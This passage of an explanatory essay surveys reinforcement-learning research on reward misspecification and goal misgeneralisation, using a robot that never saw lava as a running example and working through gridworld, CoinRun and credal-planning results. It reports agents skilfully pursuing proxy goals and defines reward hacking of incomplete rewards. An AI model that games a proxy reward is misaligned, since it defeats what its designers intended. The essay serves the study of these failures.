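where φ₁ is always 1, φ₂ is the number of steps and φ₃ is the number of lava cells. It takes the route with the highest prediction. After each trip it compares the prediction with the actual score G and adjusts every weight to make the squared error smaller. The derivative of ½(G − V)² with respect to wᵢ is −(G − V)φᵢ, so gradient descent gives

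change in wᵢ = α × (G − V(ξ)) × φᵢ(ξ),

where α is a small positive number called the *learning rate*.

Let α be 0.01 and let all the weights start at 0. On its first trip the robot takes 4 steps over dirt and scores 6. It had predicted 0, so the error is 6.

| Input | Value on this trip | Change in its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.01 × 6 × 1 = 0.06 |
| Steps | 4 | 0.01 × 6 × 4 = 0.24 |
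| Lava cells | 0 | 0.01 × 6 × 0 = 0 |

The lava weight doesn't change on this or any other lava-free trip, however large the error, because its update is a multiple of zero. After enough trips of different lengths, the other two weights approach 10 and −1, which correctly predict a score of 10 minus the number of steps.

Many methods update after every step, using an estimate of future reward instead of the final score. Their updates to a weighted sum contain the same factor φᵢ, so the result is the same. A Q-learner with a separate table entry for each state and action has a similar problem, because the entry for driving into lava changes only when the robot drives into lava.

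The robot's route on the small grid therefore depends on the lava weight's starting value. If the weight starts at 0, the robot predicts 6 for the short route and 2 for the detour, and drives through the lava. Engineers often start weights at small random numbers, but a start of −0.3 would only reduce the prediction for the short route to 5.7. The robot takes the detour only if the weight starts below −4, and an engineer who chose such a number would already have thought of the hazard. Some training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each update, which would pull the lava weight back towards zero.

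### Lava seen as a colour

That robot had an input that detected only lava. A robot with a camera would see colours, and other things can be the same colour as lava.

Suppose a learner estimates the value of each cell from its amounts of red, green and blue. Grass is pure green and worth −0.2. The target is yellow, which is red plus green, and worth +1. The learner fits a weighted sum with no *intercept* (a constant added to every prediction). The green weight must then be −0.2 to match the value of grass. The red and green weights must add up to 1 to match the value of the target, so the red weight is 1.2.

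| Terrain | Red | Green | Value in training | Value from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Lava | 1 | 0 | None | +1.2 |

Pure red lava gets a value of +1.2, so the robot prefers it to the target. The learner made no error on its training data. Red appeared only in the target, which was worth +1 rather than −0.2, so the fit assigned the full difference of 1.2 to red.

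Adding an intercept would help only a little. The data would no longer determine lava's value, but gradient descent from zero weights would split the −0.2 for grass equally between the intercept and the green weight, giving lava a value of +1.1. Without an intercept, worst-case planning would not help, because every linear fit gives lava +1.2. Deep blue water, by contrast, would keep a value of 0, because nothing in training contained any blue.

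### What a deep network changes

A *deep network* passes its input through several layers and builds its own features along the way, so practice on grass can change its response to lava. When a small gradient update corrects an error at situation x, the output at another situation x′ changes by roughly

α × (error at x) × ∇V(x)·∇V(x′).

Here ∇V(x) lists how much the output at x changes with a small change in each of the network's parameters. The dot product is large when the outputs in the two situations depend on the same parameters in the same way. For a weighted sum, ∇V(x) is the list of features. A separate input for lava then adds nothing to the product, but if the robot sees only colours, lava and the target share the feature red, which does add to it.

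In a deep network these products change as training builds new features, so it is hard to predict which learned response will carry over to lava. It may be a good one. Turner gives the example of an animal that already runs from wolves and, after a bear frightens it, learns to run from large furry animals in general. Similarly, a network that had learned to avoid bonfires might also avoid lava, but it might equally treat lava as it would a sunlit path.

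A deep network with a separate lava input could still steer the robot either toward lava or away from it. The input is always zero in training, so gradient descent leaves its connections to the first layer at their random starting values while it changes the later layers. When the robot meets lava, those random connections send a signal into layers that were never trained to handle it.

### A robot that trained beside lava

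Leike and colleagues' lava gridworld tests whether a correct penalty in training is enough to make an agent safe. The agent has to cross a lava lake by a bridge to reach a goal. It receives 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. Lava is present throughout training, and the reward is the same as the hidden performance function, so the agent receives the correct penalty for falling in. In the test, the bridge is one cell higher or lower than in training. Leike and colleagues deliberately trained the agents on a single layout, because practice on many layouts would have made the test much easier.

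The researchers trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow learns to estimate the value of each action, while A2C learns a policy alongside a value estimate. Both received the board as a grid of numbers and used a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each trained for a million steps, with 20 random seeds, and they discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

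On the test layout, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. For comparison, reaching the goal in 12 steps would score 38, and bumping into a wall for all 100 steps would score −100. The agents behaved erratically, sometimes running straight at the lava and sometimes pushing against the same wall for the whole run.

Even a correct penalty in training is not enough to make an agent safe in deployment. If training uses only one layout, an agent that recognises and avoids lava earns no more reward than one that has memorised a safe series of moves. Langosco, Koch and colleagues note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that learning algorithms tend to memorise simple action sequences when their training environments lack variety. Moving the bridge by one cell would make such a sequence fail.

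Leike and colleagues suggest prioritising specification problems over robustness problems. An agent that became more robust would probably collect more reward, so it has an incentive to improve, whereas a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. This argument is persuasive for an agent that is still learning, but once learning has stopped, the reward a policy loses in the lava no longer changes it.

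An agent can also make many mistakes while learning from a penalty. In another of their grids, both agents had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. They learned to do it, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. That many accidents are acceptable in simulation, but they might destroy a physical robot.

### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

The agents in the lava test mostly blundered. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

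Shah and colleagues define this failure by behaviour. The agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, by which they mean that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. But its behaviour there must fit a different goal that also fitted its behaviour in training. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test that compares two explanations of an agent's path τ:

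p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), over possible reward functions R,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), over possible fixed policies d.

The first sum gives the probability of the path if it came from something pursuing a reward, and the second gives its probability if it came from a mechanism with no goal. If the agent earns little reward and the first probability is higher on average, its goal has misgeneralised. They tested this in a small maze. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and acted randomly elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

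Competence can make a failure worse. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world. It earned a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. In training, it sometimes had an expert partner, which it learned to follow. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed this partner around the obstacles, kept incurring penalties and did far worse than a random policy. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

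This agent could observe the rewards it had already received, so it had evidence that something was wrong. But following its partner had always worked in training, and it had not learned to stop when penalties arrived. A robot that detects damage from its first lava cell could likewise go on to enter a second.

### Coins, keys and monsters

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test, the researchers put it in a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored it and continued skilfully to the end of the level.

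The reward was correct throughout, and the agent received it for reaching a coin. Because the coin was always at the end of the level in training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. In the test, Langosco and colleagues' agent still missed the coin slightly less often than they would expect from an agent that could not see coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and found that their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident.

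Langosco and colleagues also examined their agent's *actor* and *critic* separately. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow, which helps to train the actor. The critic gave high values to images from the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that maximised this estimate would have stopped there. Instead, the actor went through the wall in all 114 runs that reached it. It had apparently learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

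In another game, the agent collects keys and earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key did well. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key-collecting was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than reward.

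Shah and colleagues found a similar effect with a penalty. Their 14-by-14 gridworld starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields give no reward by themselves. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

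The researchers trained some agents on runs of 25 steps and tested them on runs of 200. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always preferred shields would have done well in training. In the longer runs, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step runs. Here the penalty for monsters did influence the policy, but the agents kept taking precautions after the danger had gone.

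In these three games, training produced a habit that matched the intended goal only under training conditions. The games are good evidence that a correct reward can lead to the wrong behaviour, but poor evidence of how often it does, because the researchers designed them to bring the problem out. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about many of their own examples. The sphere-following agent is stronger evidence because they found it among existing systems, but it is a single case.

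### Never seen, or always seen together

Lava and the CoinRun coin are unidentified for different reasons. Alice's robot has never seen lava, whereas the CoinRun agent saw a coin on every level, but always at the end.

Suppose an agent values a place in CoinRun at

w_coin × coin + w_end × end,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. In training both are 1 or both are 0, so the value is either w_coin + w_end or zero. Training can fix the sum at 10, but 10 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 10. With lava, training does not constrain the weight even in combination with another.

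A linear learner that started both weights at zero would update them equally and finish with 5 and 5, so it would still value a coin in the middle of a level. A deep network may not divide the credit equally. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour features that are simpler or that suit its *inductive bias*, the learning method's tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. In one of their mazes, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, so the reward did not distinguish colour from shape. When tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

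When features always occur together, an agent can also learn a preference in reverse. In Shah and colleagues' example, an assistant learns how Alice books flights from two of her past choices. She dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, with true weights of −1 for price, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights. The assistant happens to settle on 1 for price, −5 for stops and 2 for night flights. These are the scores for the first list of flights.

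| Flight | Price | Stops | At night? | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one she chose | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Alternative | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Alternative | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights correctly predict her choice, and they also agree on the second list. The only nonstop flight on each list left at night, so the assistant could mistake her dislike of stops for a preference for night flights. If it does, and later chooses between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both nonstop, it will pick the night flight, which she likes less.

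The same hazard can fall on either side of this distinction, depending on what the robot perceives. If the robot has a separate input for lava, it has never seen that feature, and a linear learner's weight on it stays at its starting value. If the robot has a colour camera, it has seen red many times, always at the target, and learns to seek it out. Alice could discover the link between red and the target by studying her training maps, just as a designer could notice that every coin lies beside a wall. Studying the maps would not lead her to lava, because none of them contains any.

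## Whether wider training and testing can close the gap

If Alice's training maps contain no lava, the obvious fix is to train on more varied maps. Researchers who attribute the failure to the policy tend to favour this, because a robot that has lost points in lava, deep water and broken glass has at least had an incentive to learn to avoid such hazards. Those who treat the reward as evidence reply that somebody has to decide what goes on the maps. Alice left lava out because she never thought of it, and she would leave it out of a larger set for the same reason.

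Each side is right about some hazards, because training on more maps helps with hazards that are rare in the simulator but not with hazards the simulator can't produce. Suppose a simulator generates training maps at random, and each map has a probability p of having lava on the short route. The chance that none of n maps has lava there is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, this chance is 37% for a set of 1,000 maps and less than 1% for a set of 5,000. If the simulator can't generate lava, p is zero and no set will include it, however large.

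### Familiar lava in new places

An agent that has encountered lava in training must still avoid it in places it has never seen. Leike and colleagues trained their agents on a single layout, while *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) varied the number of training layouts. Each grid is five cells by five, with one lava cell and one goal. The agent gets +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for touching the lava and 0 if it reaches neither within 50 steps. In the harder version, it sees only the cells around it and uncovers the map as it moves.

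The standard agent was a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning. It trained for a million runs and then attempted each grid in a new set from the same generator once. Even after training on 1,000 grids, it drove into lava on some of the new ones. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended in the lava instead of harmlessly running out of time. Kenton and colleagues present the catastrophe rates only as curves on a chart. They also cite earlier work in which an agent generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 similar grids, though that work did not measure safety separately.

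Two additions reduced the number of catastrophes significantly, even with few training grids. One was an *ensemble* of nine networks, trained separately from different random starting points. The agent averaged their value estimates. In one example, one of the networks rated a step into the lava as the best action, but the average did not. The other addition was a *blocker*, a separate network that learned from the agent's training record which actions had ended in lava. If the blocker predicted too high a chance of catastrophe for an action, the agent tried its next-best action, and the run ended if no action passed. With more than 100 training grids, agents with the blocker alone solved fewer new grids than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker stopped too many safe moves.

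Ensembles did not significantly reduce catastrophes in a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only obstacle. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. One reason for the result may be the delay between a dangerous action and its consequence. In the gridworld, a dangerous action leads to lava one step later, but in CoinRun a jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent can't change course in the air. The researchers suspect that combining agents also made the movements less coherent from one step to the next.

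The spread of the five agents' value estimates helped predict a fall one step ahead when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less when they had trained on more levels or when the prediction was made further ahead. A warning one step before landing is too late for the agent to act on, so it is useful only if a person can intervene in some way that the agent can't.

These experiments tested wide training under favourable conditions, since lava appeared throughout training, its penalty was correct, and the test grids came from the same generator as the training grids. The ensemble and the blocker therefore made agents better at avoiding a known hazard in new places. The blocker learns from recorded accidents, so it could not protect against a new hazard unless that hazard happened to resemble lava.

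The order of training can matter as well as its breadth. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tested whether agents do better if they practise on simpler versions of a task before facing denser hazards. This did not help in one navigation task, but it helped every algorithm except one in a reaching task. Agents that first trained on the same reaching task without safety limits mostly broke the limits when they were later imposed.

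### When revealing levels are rare

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how often a hazard must appear before training corrects the agent. It compares a true goal with a proxy goal across many *levels*, which for Alice's robot are maps.

They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Lava-free maps are non-distinguishing for a robot that ignores lava, because the lava weight has no effect there. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true score by more than a chosen amount, C. The small grid is distinguishing for any C below 6, because a robot with a zero lava weight scores −4 there when it could have scored 2.

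Suppose 1% of Alice's training maps are copies of the small grid, the rest have no lava, and the penalty is correct. A robot that ignores lava loses 6 points on one map in 100, or 0.06 points per trip on average. Training rarely finds exactly the best policy. If it stops within 0.1 points of the best average, it may produce this robot. If 90% of the maps in deployment have lava on the short route, the same robot loses 5.4 points per trip on average.

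The theorem generalises this. Scale the scores so that they lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, and let ε be the distance from the best average score at which training may stop. If α ≤ ε, some policy meets the training standard and still pursues the proxy goal in deployment, where it loses more than βC on average. The proof constructs one:

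1. Take a policy that is best for the proxy goal on every level and loses more than C on each distinguishing level.
2. On the non-distinguishing levels, this policy is also best for the true goal, so it loses nothing.
3. On the distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε.
4. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

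α is zero on Alice's original maps, so the condition holds however thorough the training is. The theorem proves only that training permits such a policy. Whether training produces it depends on the learning method's inductive bias.

### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has most to gain. The *regret* of a policy π on a level θ is the gap between the best possible score there and the score the policy gets:

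G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

*Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. A program called the *adversary* searches for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. A robot that ignores lava has no regret on lava-free maps and a regret of 6 on the small grid. An ideal adversary would therefore present the small grid on every trip, which would raise the robot's average loss from 0.06 to 6.

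If the policy can observe which level it is on, a single policy could be best on all of them, so the smallest possible maximum regret, the minimax optimum, is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, so its average score on any mix of the available levels is within ε of the best possible. When the agent can see only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

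Searching for levels with low scores would work less well than searching for levels with high regret. If a wall surrounds the target, every robot scores badly, so an adversary seeking low scores could keep presenting that level even though the robot cannot learn anything from it. An adversary seeking high regret would skip the level because its regret is zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three gridworlds where a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. For ordinary training, they drew levels at random from a fixed mix. Distinguishing levels made up 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100% of the mix. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

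| Gridworld | What coincides in non-distinguishing levels | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The cheese is in the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | The cheese and the dish are in the same place | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Keys are scarce, so collecting them all is sensible | About 10% |

The share varies with the game. Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin on 2% of CoinRun training levels was enough.

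One of the regret-based methods stores high-regret levels from the random draws and replays them. Another does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the first gridworld, every version learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some needed fewer. When the researchers calculated regret exactly, the editing method learned the right goal in all three gridworlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

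Exact regret is seldom available because, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out, calculating it requires the optimal policy, which is out of reach in complex environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried using the agent's highest score so far on a level as an estimate of the best possible score. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. The agent seldom scored well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret was unreliable on the levels that mattered. *Dreaming in Code* uses a different measure, which favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time. That measure could miss the small grid, because a robot that always takes the short route never solves it.

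The results most relevant to lava are those where the original training mix contained no distinguishing levels. The editing method failed when its edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. It learned the right goal when the researchers allowed edits that could, such as moving the cheese away from the corner. Alice would likewise need an editor that can add lava, because rearranging dirt, grass and walls will never produce any.

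### What the guarantee assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train on distinguishing levels once the method identifies them, and that the reward on those levels is correct. If Alice set the lava weight to −10 but had no lava on her maps, only the first assumption is in doubt, and a sufficiently broad simulator could solve her problem.

If the designer left lava out of the reward function, a broader simulator makes things worse, because the adversary that chooses the training maps calculates regret from that faulty function. A robot that happens to take the detour around lava scores 2 where the short route through it would score 6, so its regret is 4. The adversary therefore keeps presenting maps with lava until the robot learns to drive through it.

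Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. They suggest that future methods could combine their approach with inverse reward design and treat the goal as uncertain in those cases. Assuming the reward is correct is least safe on rare levels, because a designer is least likely to have considered them.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) also generates training scenarios in sequence to improve a probabilistic safety guarantee. Such a guarantee still depends on which scenarios the generator can produce and on a correct definition of safety.

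### Questions that expose a forgotten penalty

Mindermann and colleagues propose checking a reward function against what its designer wants by asking her a series of questions, a method they call *active inverse reward design*. In their flight example, the designer, Alice, forgot to penalise overnight flights. Each question offers her a small set of reward functions, and she picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment.

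The questions are informative because their options can all be mediocre. One question offers two reward functions that ignore stops, one of which would lead the agent to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice would normally choose neither, but her preference for the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Picking the best of four reward functions has only four possible answers, whereas comparing them in pairs can reveal their full order, which has 24 possibilities.

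The assistant asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)],

where H measures uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answers the assistant can't predict. The second rules out questions that Alice would answer almost at random even if the assistant knew her true reward. In tests with simulated designers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Selecting the questions for their information improved the results further.

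Like ordinary inverse reward design, active inverse reward design can't recover a weight for something absent from the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues give lava as an example. The active version finds penalties for things that were present in training but that the agent happened to leave alone.

Liampas extended the questions to batches of environments that the agent encounters after deployment. In one experiment, each new batch introduced features that had been zero in all earlier ones. The agent reached optimal performance after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. New features therefore required few extra answers, but the agent could ask about them only after encountering them, and had to rely on cautious planning until then. The simulated person answered from the true reward function, so it could not overlook a hazard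 the way Alice did.

### Showing the designer where the reward may fail

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, choose environments for the designer to inspect. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward function that works in the current environments.
2. The robot uses inverse reward design to estimate which true rewards are plausible.
3. It samples new environments from a simulator and selects the one where the designer's next reward function should be most informative.
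4. The designer sees how the robot would behave there and revises the reward.

They tested this on a simulated car that merges into the left lane, with a reward function made of six weighted terms. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution designed rewards over four rounds. The method led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the track, than showing the experts random environments or the most crowded roads. Some of the revealing environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other vehicles where the current reward led the car to crash.

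Alice has the advantage of seeing the whole scene. If a proposed map contained lava, she would notice the robot driving into it even if her reward function had no lava term. She can then add a feature, and the method recalculates what her earlier designs imply. But the driving simulator varied only the positions of vehicles and obstacles, so the experiment did not test whether designers can discover a new type of hazard. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the development environments include every deployment scenario.

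### Learning from demonstrations in chosen places

A robot can also choose where people demonstrate a task. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a few demonstrations are enough if the robot can choose any task. In their construction, a person in a given state can stay there or leave for a neutral state, and the robot adds a known bonus for staying. Suppose the robot knows only that the lava weight is between −16 and 0. If Alice leaves the lava despite a bonus of 8, the weight is below −8. If she then stays for a bonus of 12, it is above −12. Each demonstration halves the remaining range, and one demonstration can test every state at once.

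When the agent cannot choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues can no longer guarantee that it identifies the reward, but they can guarantee a limit on its mistakes. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features, so doubling the features slightly more than quadruples the limit. If Alice reviews each plan in advance, she only has to give a demonstration when the robot makes a mistake, but if she finds out afterwards, she may already have lost the robot. Both results require lava to be on the robot's list of states or features.

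*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) tested a practical version in mazes with three goals and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze, an expert always walks to the nearest goal and reveals nothing about the others. The method moves obstacles to create the maze where its current reward estimate should do worst, collects two demonstrations and repeats. After three mazes it had located all the goals and most of the lava. Randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals, and some had no solution.

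Choosing environments this way did not always beat random choice. In a continuous maze task, the rewards it learned yielded 71% of expert performance on unseen test mazes, compared with 53% for random choice. In two of three simulated robot tasks, random choice did about as well on unseen variants. The method's guarantee also covers only the environments it can choose from, and the discrete mazes all contained the lava from the start.

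### The same problem in learned reward models

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, proves that a reward model can have a low average error on its training distribution and still lead to a policy with high regret. Designers who learn a reward model from human feedback therefore cannot conclude from a low error that no important penalty is missing.

Suppose one cell in 10,000 in the training data for Alice's grid is lava, and the model scores every other cell correctly but gives lava 0 instead of −10. Its average error is 10/10,000, or 0.001. A policy that maximises the learned reward still takes the short route and loses 6 points. If lava were ten times rarer in the data, the error would be ten times smaller, but the loss would be the same. For any error limit, however strict, there is a data distribution on which a model can meet the limit and still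 send the robot through lava.

If the data distribution is fixed and covers every possibility, a low enough average error ensures safe behaviour. When one cell in 10,000 is lava, a model that is accurate on everything else sends the robot through the lava only if it is off by at least 6 on lava, which makes its average error at least 0.0006. If its average error is smaller, it sends the robot around. But if the data contain no lava, a model with zero error on the data can still send the robot through it.

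Making the reward narrower does not solve the problem either. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. The paper shows that a proxy made by leaving out terms is usually still hackable. Alice's function without a lava term is hackable because switching from the detour to the short route raises the proxy score and lowers the true one.

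The usual way of testing a learned reward can also hide its faults. McKinney, Duan and colleagues observe in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that researchers have mainly examined the policy trained alongside the reward model. The same reward model may fail to train a new policy from scratch. Training a new agent on the finished reward is therefore a stricter test, although it still can't reveal errors about hazards missing from the test environment.

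### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The lava and cheese experiments tested new arrangements of familiar objects. A more direct test would train agents with correct penalties for a growing number of hazard types, then test them on new types. If accidents with the new types kept falling as the number of training types rose, wide training would be teaching agents something general about danger. If accidents fell only for hazards that looked like the old ones, designers would still need to anticipate each family of hazards.

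The new hazards would need to show some sign of danger, such as heat or damage to nearby objects, because otherwise no policy could avoid them at first sight. But they should not share a colour or shape with the old ones, or the test would measure only whether the agent recognises visual similarity. Researchers could run a version of this test on a much larger scale with language models, whose safety training can cover many kinds of harm.

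The claim that designers cannot list every hazard needs evidence about what designers miss in practice. One team could build a simulator and a reward function for a real robot, while another recorded the robot's accidents and near misses in deployment. They could then count how many of these incidents the simulator could have produced, and how many of that group the reward function scored correctly. If nearly all the incidents passed both checks, the priority would be better training on the existing simulator. If many involved hazards missing from the simulator, the priority would be a method that works without a list of hazards. The result would probably differ between a warehouse with a fixed layout and a public street.

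## Whether caution toward the unfamiliar works and what it costs

A robot that avoids whatever it does not recognise does not need a list of hazards, but it must be able to tell when it lacks information and respond to that without becoming useless. The Lavaland experiments counted only how often the robot entered lava, so they did not test the second requirement, but later work measured both.

### A hazard with no accidents on record

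Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, simulated a car that must reach a target on an 11-by-13 grid. The reward is −1 for each step, +40 for reaching the target and −8 for a crash, which ends the trip. The short route crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so the chance of crashing on the way is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

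| Route | Steps | Return without a crash | Chance of a crash | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 8 | 32 | 27% | 20.4 |
| Detour | 26 | 14 | 0% | 14 |

The short route is better on average, so only a designer who cares especially about bad outcomes would want the car to go around.

The car plans from a fixed record of earlier driving and cannot collect more. The record contains 1,000 crash-free visits to every ordinary cell but only k visits to each hazard cell, with k between 1 and 50. Löhr and colleagues compared three planners:

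- The *average* planner estimates each cell's crash probability as crashes divided by visits, and maximises the average return.
- The *point-estimate* planner uses the same probabilities but maximises the average return over the worst tenth of trips, a measure called *conditional value at risk*.
- The *credal* planner also looks at the worst tenth of trips, but it keeps a range of crash probabilities for each cell and assumes whichever value in the range is worst for its plan.

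A probability stays in the credal planner's range if it makes the record at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. For a cell with k visits and no crashes, the best-fitting probability is zero, which makes a clean record certain. A crash probability of p makes the same record likely to degree (1 − p)ᵏ. The top of the range is therefore the value at which (1 − p)ᵏ equals 0.15:

p_max = 1 − 0.15^(1/k).

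This is 85% after one clean visit, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty.

Dangerous cells often have clean records. A cell with a 10% crash risk, for example, has a 43% chance of showing no crash in eight visits. If all three cells on the short route have clean records, the point-estimate planner sets their crash probabilities to zero, calculates a return of 32 for even its worst trips, and takes the short route. After eight clean visits to each cell, the credal planner allows for a crash on up to 51% of trips. At that rate, the worst tenth of trips are all crashes, so it takes the detour.

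The credal planner never crashed at any value of k, while the average planner crashed on about 27% of trips. The point-estimate planner was unsafe as long as the record held too few crashes to reveal the danger. It had the same risk-averse objective as the credal planner, so comparing the two isolates the effect of keeping a range of probabilities. Risk aversion did not protect the point-estimate planner when its single probability estimate was wrong.

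The result held on a map with 8,126 free cells, where the short route crossed twelve hazard cells and about 13.5% of trips along it ended in a crash. The point-estimate planner still took the short route with up to 67 visits per hazard cell, and became reliably safe only at 167. The credal planner took the detour from the first visit onward, which reduced the average return by about 3%.

This is good evidence about one of the two kinds of absent penalty. The reward already penalised crashes, and only their probability was unknown. Alice's robot would be in the same position if she had set the lava weight to −10 and then let it plan on a map with lava whose effects it had hardly sampled. If she had left lava out of the reward, the same planner would consider every possible probability of an event that carries no penalty. It would also need a range of weights, which inverse reward design supplies.

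The detour also has to look safe. After 1,000 crash-free visits to each cell, the credal planner still allows a crash probability of 0.19% per cell, or 4.6% over the detour's 25 cells. With 100 visits per cell, the risk over the whole detour would be about 38%. A car in completely unfamiliar surroundings would have no route that looked safe.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

On a small grid, the car can count its visits to each cell. A robot with a camera never receives exactly the same image twice, so it has to judge which past images are similar enough to count. Löhr and colleagues compare a new input with the training examples using the internal features of a trained network. Closer examples contribute more evidence, and the range of probabilities widens as the total evidence falls.

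Networks trained on images of blood cells were then shown other medical images. The score below is the chance that a network assigns higher uncertainty to a random unfamiliar image than to a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Unfamiliar images | Disagreement among ten networks | Evidence from nearby examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 0.497 | 0.999 |
| Retinas | 0.089 | 0.995 |
| Breast scans | 0.043 | 0.983 |

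Disagreement among separately trained networks is a common measure of uncertainty, but here it was usually lower for unfamiliar images. The networks disagreed less about retinas than about the blood cells they had trained on. Yet the two methods did about equally well on a standard test with everyday photographs, scoring 0.917 and 0.931. An agent can therefore recognise some unfamiliar inputs, but success on one kind of data does not reliably predict success on another.

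Counting nearby examples can also fail, because it depends on which differences the network's features preserve. If a network learned in training to ignore the difference between lava and a red doormat, the many doormats it had seen would count as evidence about lava. Löhr and colleagues say this sensitivity to the features needs closer study.

### The price of avoiding harmless surprises

An unfamiliar thing may also be harmless, or better than anything the agent knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their worst-case planner would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as it would avoid lava.

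If the hazard cells in the driving task were in fact safe, the short route would return 32 on every trip, and a car that took the detour would lose 18 points each time. Even after 50 visits to each cell without a crash, the worst-case crash probability for the three cells together would be about 11%. Crashes could then make up the entire worst tenth of trips, so the credal planner would keep taking the detour. It would also never make the visits that could change its plan, because it never drives on those cells.

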